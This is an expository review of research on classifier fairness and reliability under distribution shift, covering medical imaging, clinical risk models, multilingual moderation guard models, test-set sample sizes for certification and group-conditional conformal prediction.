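In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing a classifier's differences between groups at one hospital also removes them at others. They used 3,456 classifiers trained on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks and six training methods, including ERM and Group DRO. For each classifier, they measured the fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the classifier misses.

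They compared patients by age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. For each attribute they chose two groups with enough images, which left out smaller groups such as Asian patients. Of these, Black women had the fewest test images, 5,027, and patients aged 18 to 40 had 7,319. With ordinary training, the gap between age groups reached 30 points. Group DRO and similar methods could close a 20-point age gap in detecting enlarged hearts while keeping about the same AUC.

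These gains did not reliably carry over to images from other hospitals. Classifiers with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but the pattern for fairness depended on the task and the groups. Among 16 combinations of task and groups, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and weakly positive in three. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age, and −0.50 for collapsed lungs by sex and race.

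The gap in error between two groups at a new hospital equals the old gap plus the difference between the groups' changes in error. One classifier trained on Californian images had almost no gap between men and women there. In Boston, the share of ill patients it classified as healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, resulting in a gap of 3.2 points. Yang and colleagues chose a new threshold for every dataset, so an outdated threshold does not explain this gap. However, both groups shared the same threshold, which may have suited one better than the other. The study does not separate that effect from a change in how disease appears in each group.

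The researchers also compared ways to choose a classifier using only data from the training hospital. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and patient attribute, picking a classifier whose features revealed little about age, sex or race worked better than picking the one with the smallest gap at the training hospital. A training method that removes such information had the smallest average gap at new sites. Some of these comparisons rest on few cases. For example, only about 44 of the 6,354 images in the Vietnamese dataset show a collapsed lung.

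A small gap between groups is also a weaker guarantee than a low worst-group error, because a developer can shrink the gap by making the classifier worse for the groups it serves best. Yang and colleagues warn of this, and found that in some tasks the fairer classifiers had less reliable predicted probabilities and lower precision.

### Different patients or a failing model

In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) try to separate a change in the patient population from a failure of the model, much as the WhyShift researchers did for census and traffic records. They used records of 10,693 patients who received a new heart valve at five Dutch hospitals, each with 1,672 to 2,672 of them. A model trained on four of the hospitals predicted which patients at the fifth would die within 30 days.

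The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's record and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs records similar to its training data well and unusual ones badly, so its reconstruction error measures how unusual a patient is. They then gave more weight to external patients who resembled the training patients, and compared the weighted error with the error from internal validation.

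Internal and external error differed at four hospitals. After weighting, the gap shrank or disappeared at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, so most of it came from a different mix of patients. At Hospital 4, error rose sharply only among the 10% of patients least similar to those in the training data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the model can still be used at the hospitals that trained it if it withholds predictions for such unusual patients.

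At Hospital 5, much of the gap remained. Its death rate was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the other four, and weighting raised it only to 2.8%. Patients with similar records may have had a lower risk there, which would be a change in the rule rather than in the inputs. But the hospital had only about 45 deaths, compared with 57 at a rate of 3.4%, and that difference could be due to chance. The hospital could also differ in something the records leave out, which weighting by recorded features can't correct.

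The study compares familiar and unusual patients using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 otherwise). Even a model that predicts a patient's true risk p exactly has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.029 for a 3% risk and 0.090 for a 10% risk. If unusual patients are also sicker, their scores will be worse even if the model predicts risk equally well for both groups. AUC, which does not have this particular flaw, also differed between the groups.

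### Publishing results by group

In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) argue that a medical model should come with a document like a medicine's package insert, listing the model's accuracy for each group, describing its training data, and warning about groups with little data. They think that a model with known weaknesses can still help, especially where doctors have no other decision support, but that disclosing these weaknesses must not become an excuse for leaving them in place.

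Their own results show that such a leaflet would be hard to read. For a model that predicts deaths in a US intensive care unit, the table gives each group's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. Random guessing scores roughly the group's death rate on this measure, so scores for groups with different death rates can't be compared directly.

| Group | Patients tested | Deaths | Score | 95% interval |
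|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,229 | 253 | 0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Black | 270 | 24 | 0.45 | 0.23–0.63 |
| Hispanic | 106 | 8 | 0.77 | 0.43–0.99 |
| Asian | 61 | 9 | 0.56 | 0.26–0.94 |

The model performed significantly better for White patients (AUC 0.89) than for Black patients (0.86), but the other comparisons by ethnicity showed no significant difference. Lack of training data is not an obvious cause, since Black patients made up 9% of the training set, more than the 3% who were Hispanic. Some of the difference may come from the measure itself, because a smaller share of the Black patients died.

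The same problem appears in a second task, where a model sorts emergency patients by urgency. When it put a woman in the most urgent category, it was right 16% of the time, compared with 27% for men. But only 1.0% of the women in the data belonged in that category, compared with 1.8% of the men. If those proportions were the same among the test patients, the model wrongly gave the top category to about 4% of the less urgent patients of each sex. A leaflet that listed only the precision figures, 16% and 27%, would suggest a failure specific to women. The labels are also a problem, because a manual check found that about 30% of them were wrong.

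### Five moderation systems in eleven languages

Content moderation has a similar problem with languages. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five freely available systems in eleven languages. The systems were a list of offensive words, an ordinary toxicity classifier, and three guard models, which are language models trained to screen what people ask of chatbots. The guard models were PolyGuard and a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard.

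The test used short sentences that native speakers had written or checked. In each language, 138 to 145 sentences expressed hatred without slurs or swearing, and 882 to 973 were harmless but looked hateful, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. The guard models were tested on at least 418 of the harmless ones. For six of the languages, the table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a hateful sentence gets a higher score than a harmless one. The last column gives the accuracy of individual native speakers, averaged over the two kinds of sentence.

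| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

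Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 fell reliably short of native speakers. Going from the small Qwen3Guard to the large one raised the average AUC in nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81 but hardly helped in Arabic and Hindi, so the gap between languages widened.

Each system also turns its scores into decisions, and the mistakes fall differently on different languages.

| System | Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
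|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | English | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Word list | Arabic | 4.3% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | Portuguese | 57.8% | 24.6% |
| Toxicity classifier | French | 41.9% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | Hindi | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | English | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| PolyGuard | Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% |

The word list matches many more of the words in English than in Arabic, so it over-flags English and misses everything in Arabic. It flags nothing in the Hindi test because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the test text. Someone who looked only at false alarms would conclude that it treats Hindi speakers best.

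The toxicity classifier uses a threshold of 0.5 for both French and Portuguese, but a harmless sentence typically scores 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. As a result, it tends to miss toxic sentences in French and flag harmless ones in Portuguese. Separate thresholds would even out these mistakes, but the classifier would still be poor because its ability to rank toxic sentences above harmless ones is close to chance in every language.

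In Arabic and Hindi, the guard models' rankings of posts are also near chance, so no threshold would make them accurate. PolyGuard's 17 training languages include both, so a complete lack of training data can't explain its poor rankings. It flags harmless posts and misses harmful ones more often in Arabic than in English, so Arabic speakers have more posts wrongly removed and get less protection.

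Three of the four model-language combinations that matched native speakers were guard models in French. The French annotators often disagreed with the labels, calling 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful, so the models look good because they were compared with a low human standard.

Sabadin and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, because all three founded or advise a company that builds detectors of harmful behaviour, the approach the paper favours over detecting harmful words. But their data and code are public, and they tested none of the company's products. The test sentences come from templates, with only about 20 templates per language for the hateful ones. The sentences are not translations of each other, so some languages may simply have harder ones. The guard models were also not built for the task they were tested on.

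### Training on every target language

Variation between languages can be much smaller. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) trained one guard model on English and ten Indian languages, with about 25,000 examples in each. On 1,964 test items per language, the model's F1 score for unsafe prompts, which combines precision and sensitivity, ranged from 0.872 in Tamil to 0.891 in English, a difference that could be due to chance.

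Using equal amounts of data in every language removed one common cause of uneven accuracy. But most of the data was machine-translated, so the test items have largely the same content across languages and are not natural speech. Scores varied more by kind of content than by language, averaging 0.923 for attempts to trick a chatbot and 0.852 for prompts about topics such as caste and religion.

The model scored lower in six related languages it was not trained on, from 0.753 in Konkani to 0.839 in Nepali, which is 4 to 13 points below its average for the trained languages. Poorer translations may explain some of the drop.

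Training on the target languages therefore helps but may not be enough. PolyGuard had been trained on all eleven languages in the test by Sabadin and colleagues, yet its AUC still ranged from 0.54 to 0.87. The two results are compatible because one test resembles the model's training data and the other was designed to differ from it.

Bramhecha and colleagues also tested IndicGuard on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones that sound dangerous. They report that the model raised no false alarms and missed 41% of unsafe prompts. However, its overall accuracy was 58.67%, almost the same as its 58.57% accuracy on unsafe prompts. With no false alarms, the two figures can be this close only if almost no prompts were labeled safe. One safe prompt out of 450 would fit all the published figures. The labels were probably wrong, in which case neither the false-alarm rate nor the miss rate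 is informative.

### Unrecorded groups and untried classifiers

Researchers can report accuracy only for groups recorded in the data. Of the six chest X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used, only two list patients' race, so nobody can check the other four for racial gaps. In fetal ultrasound, nine of 78 studies recorded the mother's ethnicity. The moderation results are broken down by language, which can hide differences between dialects. Sabadin and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

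A recorded gap also does not show how much of the error a better classifier could avoid, since some of it may come from conflict between groups or from noisy labels. To find out, someone has to get a better result on the same cases. Native speakers did better on the Arabic and Hindi sentences, which shows that the sentences contain enough information to separate most of the hateful ones from the rest. The toxicity classifier also ranked the Hindi sentences better than all three guard models did.

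In the X-ray study, the researchers compared their choices with whichever of their trained classifiers turned out to be fairest at each new site. An untried method might have done better still. For the heart patients at Hospital 5, Azizmalayeri and colleagues give no separate result for a model trained on that hospital's own patients, so it is unclear whether the remaining error there comes from the model or from deaths that the records could not have predicted.

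## What test data can certify

Roller and colleagues could test their intensive-care model on only 61 Asian patients, so its score for that group could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.94. Before promising a hospital that a finished classifier meets its target on every group, a developer has to work out how many labelled test cases that promise requires.

### Counting tests without errors

Suppose a classifier's true error on a group is 1% or more. The chance that it labels n random members of the group without a single mistake is then at most 0.99^n. This falls to 5% at

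n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298,

so about 300 error-free tests show, with 95% confidence, that the error is below 1%. For other small targets the number is roughly 3 divided by the target.

If the developer tests 100 groups with 300 cases each, and the true error is just above 1% in all of them, about five groups will pass by luck. The chance of at least one false pass is at most the sum of the groups' separate chances, so the developer can keep it below 5% by limiting each group's chance to 0.05/100 = 0.0005. This requires ln 0.0005 / ln 0.99 ≈ 757 error-free tests per group, or about 76,000 in all.

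The number of test cases needed per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. For the 59,049 groups in the first section, it is about 1,390 per group. A patient counts towards every group they belong to, so a random sample of about 28,000 patients would supply enough cases for any group that makes up 5% of patients. A group that makes up 0.1% would need a sample of about 1.4 million.

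A classifier that meets the target can still fail a test that allows no errors. One with a true error of 0.5% is within the 1% target but has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 300 tests. To have a 50% chance of making no errors in all 76,000 tests, a classifier would need an error of about one in 110,000. The developer can instead allow a few errors and test more cases. For one group, one error in 473 tests or two in 628 gives the same 95% confidence as none in 299. If the true error is 0.5%, a test that the classifier has a 90% chance of passing needs about 2,500 cases and allows 17 errors.

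These numbers hold only if the test labels are correct. Noisy labels raise them sharply, which is why certification was the part of learning from many noisy domains that needed the most data.

### Why the lowest score misleads in both directions

Most published worst-group scores are based on far fewer cases. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 images of waterbirds on land, the rarest group in training. If a classifier gets 90% of them right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/133) = 2.6 points, so the 95% margin is about ±5 points. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 642 test images for this group and 180 for blond men in CelebA, which give margins of about ±2 and ±4 points at 90% accuracy. Two classifiers tested on the same images often make the same mistakes, so the difference between their scores can be less uncertain than either score.

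The lowest group score on a test tends to underestimate a classifier's true worst-group accuracy. Suppose the true accuracy is 90% on each of four groups, and the developer tests the classifier on 133 images from each. Some groups will score above 90% by chance and some below, and the lowest score will usually be below. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) calculates that the lowest of four normally distributed scores is on average 1.03 standard errors below the mean. The reported worst-group accuracy would therefore average 87.3%. With 100 such groups it would average about 83%, although the true accuracy would still be 90% on every group.

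Choosing between classifiers by their worst-group score pushes the winner's score up instead. Suppose the developer trains 50 classifiers, all with a true accuracy of 90% on each of the four groups, and keeps the one with the highest worst-group score. If the classifiers make their mistakes independently, the winner's score averages about 91%. On fresh images its score would average 87.3%, like those of the other 49, because the winner was just luckier on these images. Real networks share many of their mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

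The developer can avoid the upward bias by choosing the classifier on one sample and certifying it on another. With only one sample, the developer has to account for every candidate in the calculation. For 50 classifiers and 100 groups, that means 5,000 claims that could be false, and the number of error-free tests needed per group rises from about 760 to 1,150. This calculation is valid only if the developer fixed all 50 classifiers before seeing the test cases.

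### The smallest subpopulation that meets the target

A list of groups may leave out the one that matters. A developer can instead consider every subpopulation that is defined by chosen attributes Z, such as age, and makes up at least a share α of the whole population. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* shows how to estimate a model's worst performance across these subpopulations from data.

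Let μ(Z) be the classifier's expected loss for people with attributes Z. The worst subpopulation of share α consists of the people with the highest μ(Z), so its loss W_α is the average of μ(Z) over the worst α of the population. An equivalent formula is easier to compute:

W_α = min over η of { η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)]/α }.

The best η is the cut-off that separates the worst α from everyone else.

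In the earlier example, the error was 2% for patients under 50 (half of all patients), 4% for those aged 50 to 70 (30%), and 14% for those over 70 (20%). For α = 1/3, the worst subpopulation contains all the over-70s and some of the middle group. With η = 4%, the formula gives 4% + 3 × 0.2 × 10% = 10%.

The developer can also set a target, the largest acceptable loss. The certificate α* is the smallest share for which the target holds on every subpopulation at least that large. If the target here is 10%, α* is 1/3, so the classifier meets that target on every age-defined subpopulation that includes at least a third of patients. If the target is 8%, α* rises to 1/2. A small α* is good because the target then holds even for small subpopulations.

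Estimating W_α is difficult because the developer sees whether the classifier was right about each patient, but never sees μ(Z). The paper's method has four steps:

1. Split the test data into parts, and use all but one of them to fit a second model that predicts the classifier's loss from Z.
2. On the remaining part, average the predicted losses over the worst α of patients.
3. Correct this average by adding the mean difference between actual and predicted losses for those same patients.
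4. Repeat the process so that each part takes a turn as the remaining one, and average the results.

The correction matters because the second model may predict too high or too low a loss for the patients it ranks worst. With the correction, the estimate's error can shrink as n^(−1/2) even if the second model's error shrinks only slightly faster than n^(−1/3). For a million cases, these rates give errors of 0.1% and 1%, ignoring constants.

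The correction can't fix a bad ranking, however. The corrected estimate is essentially the actual loss of the patients whom the second model ranked worst. If that model fails to flag an age band where the classifier does badly, the estimate will be too low and the certificate too optimistic. The paper's finite-sample error bounds include a term for this kind of mistake. The bounds grow in proportion to 1/α, so at α = 5% they are 20 times as wide as for the whole population.

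The developer still has to choose α and Z. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the paper suggests α = 5%, the share of patients in the smallest racial group aged 50 or over. The model's error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone, so leaving one out could hide the patients for whom the model is least accurate.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

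Labels are expensive, so many researchers have tried to estimate accuracy on new data from the inputs alone. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can do this for every classifier without an assumption about the kind of shift, even with exact knowledge of the labelled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs.

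To see why, suppose two classifiers differ only in that one flags patients who cough and the other does not. If a share c of target patients cough and a share r of those are ill, flagging the patients who cough changes the error by c(1 − 2r). The developer can measure c from the unlabelled data, and could therefore calculate r if both classifiers' errors were known. A method that could estimate every classifier's error would therefore reveal the target's labelling rule, but earlier sections showed that unlabelled data alone don't determine that rule.

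Garg and colleagues also show that knowing the shift is one of two familiar kinds is not enough. Their example uses normal distributions, but a simpler one works the same way. At the source hospital, half the patients are ill, and 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones cough, so 40% cough overall. A classifier that flags everyone who coughs is wrong about 30% of patients. At the target hospital, 52% of patients cough.

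| What stayed the same | Patients who are ill | Error at the target |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of illness given a cough or no cough (covariate shift) | 55% | 29% |
| The chance of a cough given illness or health (label shift) | 80% | 36% |

The unlabelled data are identical in the two rows, so any estimator that is right about one is wrong about the other.

In practice, estimators can still do well on shifts that suit them. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses the network's confidence in its answers. If a network is wrong on 10% of source cases, ATC finds the confidence threshold that 10% of source cases fall below, perhaps 0.7. If 25% of target cases fall below 0.7, ATC estimates a target error of 25%. In their tests, ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods.

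ATC works badly if a network is confidently wrong, as networks often are when they rely on a spurious feature. Yu and colleagues tested ten estimators on 29 datasets. For each dataset, they ranked trained models by estimated accuracy and by actual accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For Waterbirds, CelebA and the CheXpert X-rays, they used accuracy on the worst group. The table shows three of the estimators. Agreement is based on how often different models give the same answer, and COT compares predicted labels with the labels in the validation data.

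| Target data | ATC | Agreement | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.96 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.92 |
| CheXpert, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 |

Nine of the ten estimators had a correlation above 0.7 on the corrupted photographs. Only one did on Waterbirds, one on CheXpert and none on CelebA.

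COT's rankings were almost exactly backwards on the bird and celebrity images, probably because each worst group contains only one label. COT's accuracy estimate falls as the mix of predicted labels moves further from the mix of labels in the validation set. Most birds in the Waterbirds validation set are landbirds, but every bird in the worst group is a waterbird. A classifier that labels the whole group correctly predicts only waterbirds, so COT gives it a low estimate.

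This explanation does not account for all of the failures. Yu and colleagues also tested five estimators, including ATC and Agreement, on single object categories in PACS, which also contain only one label but have no strong spurious feature. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 for every category, which supports their view that spurious features cause many of the failures. Such estimators are therefore least reliable on the groups where a worst-group guarantee is most needed.

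### Certifying a set of labels

If a classifier returns sets of labels, as in an earlier section, a developer can certify its coverage, which is how often the set contains the right label. Conformal prediction achieves a chosen coverage with any classifier, however inaccurate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version, called split conformal prediction. For a coverage of 90%, it works as follows:

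1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits an input badly, such as one minus the probability the classifier gives to that label.
2. Compute the score of the correct label for each of n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For each new input, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

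With 99 calibration cases, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If a new patient comes from the same distribution, the score of that patient's correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the calibration scores. The score is within the threshold for 90 of those ranks, so the coverage is 90%.

This figure is an average over calibration samples as well as patients. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, shows that the coverage from one sample of n cases typically differs from the target by about √(0.9 × 0.1/n), which is 3 percentage points for 100 cases and 0.3 for 10,000. The same formula gives the standard error of a measured accuracy of 90%.

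### Why no method can cover every individual

An average coverage of 90% can hide a group with very low coverage, just as average accuracy can hide a group with low accuracy. Ideally, a prediction set would have a 90% chance of containing the right label for each input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) recounts proofs by Vovk (2012) and by Lei and Wasserman (2014) that no useful method can guarantee this for all distributions when inputs vary continuously.

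Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that starts with any input x and any label y, however implausible. The proof changes the population slightly, so that one case in a million is exactly x with label y. A sample of 1,000 cases has at most a 0.1% chance of including one of these, so the method almost always receives the same data as before. But in the changed population, y is always the correct label for x, so the guarantee requires the set for x to include y at least 90% of the time. The method must therefore include y at least 89.9% of the time in the original population too. Making the added cases even rarer brings this bound as close to 90% as we like, and the argument works for every label. The method is therefore no more informative than one that ignores the data and returns every label 90% of the time and no labels otherwise.

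Barber and colleagues asked whether it helps to require coverage only for subpopulations above a certain size. Aiming for 99.5% coverage overall is an easy way to get 90% on every subpopulation with at least a 5% share, because by the err/α formula the failure rate in any such subpopulation is at most 0.5/5 = 10%. Barber and colleagues prove that, for predicting numbers from continuous inputs, no method can do essentially better than this or a randomised variant of it. If prediction errors are normally distributed, a 99.5% interval is about 70% wider than a 90% one.

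Restricting the family of subpopulations makes useful guarantees possible again. Barber and colleagues show that their method can produce nearly the best intervals of its type if, ignoring logarithmic factors, the family's VC dimension is well below the number of calibration cases in the smallest group. If the VC dimension is more than about twice the size of the whole sample, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee again requires the wide intervals.

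### A separate threshold for each group

When there are only a few groups and they don't overlap, the developer can run split conformal prediction separately in each one, which gives every group its own threshold and at least 90% coverage. Each group needs at least nine calibration cases. With fewer, the required position in the ranking doesn't exist, and the method has to return every label.

The method also works when the group depends on the unknown label, as in Waterbirds. The developer tests each possible label against the threshold for the group the example would belong to if that label were correct. For a photograph with a land background, "waterbird" has to meet the threshold for waterbirds on land, and "landbird" has to meet the threshold for landbirds on land.

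Overlapping groups need more care, because a patient may belong to several groups with different thresholds. Barber and colleagues essentially use the widest interval from any of the patient's groups, which is safe but can be far too wide. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, instead fit a threshold that adds up an adjustment for each group a person belongs to. With a small random element, this gives exactly 90% coverage in every listed group. Without it, a group's coverage is at least 90% and exceeds that by at most

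(number of groups)/((n + 1) × share of the group).

For 100 groups and a 5% share, this limit is 2 points with 100,000 calibration cases. With 10,000 cases, it is 20 points, which is too large to rule anything out.

Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, build one set predictor for each group and combine them with the multi-group algorithms from an earlier section. The shortfall in a group's coverage shrinks with the square root of that group's sample size and depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm. However, the loss in their method counts only missed labels, so the guarantee alone doesn't keep the sets small.

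### Separate thresholds compared with robust training

In November 2026, Octadion and colleagues tested which matters more, how a developer trains a classifier or how they set its thresholds. They took features from four pretrained networks and trained the last layer by up to five methods, including ordinary training, Group DRO and retraining on balanced groups. They then applied conformal prediction with a coverage target of 90%. The calibration data followed a strong spurious pattern, so waterbirds on land made up only 2.5% of the Waterbirds cases.

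The table gives worst-group coverage for some of the networks. The last two columns show how much it varied between training methods.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training, one threshold | Ordinary training, separate thresholds | Range across methods, one threshold | Range across methods, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 87.0% | 29.0 points | 0.8 points |
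| Waterbirds, CLIP | 50.9% | 85.4% | 35.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Waterbirds, DINOv2 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 4.9 points | 2.4 points |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 88.0% | 7.1 points | 0.3 points |
| CelebA, CLIP | 82.2% | 88.6% | 5.9 points | 0.3 points |

With CLIP and one threshold, the prediction sets contained the right label for 51% of waterbirds on land but 89% of all images. Separate thresholds raised the worst group's coverage to 85% without changing the classifier. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups also reached 85% with one threshold, so robust training works in some cases too.

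The worst-group figures for separate thresholds are all below 90%, but the guarantee may still hold. Each figure is an average of the lowest of four noisy scores, so it has the downward bias described above. When Octadion and colleagues simulated a procedure with exactly 90% coverage in every group, the lowest score averaged 87.0% for Waterbirds and 88.5% for CelebA. The experiments gave 86.6% and 88.0%.

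Separate thresholds do better on coverage, as expected, since they target each group's coverage directly. Octadion and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the size of the difference as their main finding. With ResNet-50 features, the ordinarily trained model classified only 51% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly. New thresholds leave those predictions unchanged, so the result doesn't mean that calibration can replace robust training.

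Separate thresholds can make the sets larger. For CLIP on Waterbirds with ordinary training, the average set grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28 for the worst group, and from 0.98 to 1.21 over all images. There are only two possible labels, so at least 28% of the worst group's sets contained both and were uninformative. But on CelebA, the average set became smaller with all four networks.

Robust training may shrink the worst group's prediction sets. With separate thresholds, the best robust method gave that group smaller sets than ordinary training in five of six comparisons. On CelebA with ResNet-50, for example, the average set size fell from 1.32 labels to 1.11. Octadion and colleagues call this only a tendency, because each comparison involves few methods and the estimates are uncertain.

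Larger sets can also affect the decisions people make with them. Octadion and colleagues cite an experiment in which Cresswell and colleagues gave prediction sets to human decision-makers. Equalising coverage between groups produced larger differences in outcomes than any other rule tested, because the sets were much larger for some groups than for others. Separate thresholds are therefore better suited to an audit with a minimum coverage requirement than to a tool whose users need a short answer.

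Both approaches usually need group labels. A developer who lacks them at deployment can predict each person's group from the features. With predicted groups, worst-group coverage stayed within 2 points of its value with true groups in 30 of 34 cases. But this means inferring traits such as gender from photographs, and Octadion and colleagues advise against it where the inferred trait would affect decisions about individuals.

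### When the group itself changes

Octadion and colleagues also varied the mixture of groups, reducing the share of images that fit the spurious pattern from 95% to 50%. With separate thresholds, worst-group coverage changed by at most 2.4 points. This follows from the mixture argument in the first section. They did not test changes within a group.

Such a change voids every certificate in this section, including α* and the conformal thresholds. The method of Gibbs and colleagues allows for a chosen family of changes in the inputs, but it still assumes the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same.

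The failure can be large. Group DRO's 89.3% accuracy on CelebA's 180 test images of blond men would certify an accuracy of at least about 85%, at 95% confidence. In the earlier test where all the blond men wore glasses, its accuracy was 25 points below that bound.

A hospital can detect a change this large with a few new labels. Suppose it labels 20 recent cases from a group and raises an alarm if the classifier gets six or more wrong. If accuracy is still 90%, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%. If accuracy has fallen to 60%, the chance of an alarm is about 87%. Small changes take many more labels to detect, and a new certificate needs as many test cases as the old one.
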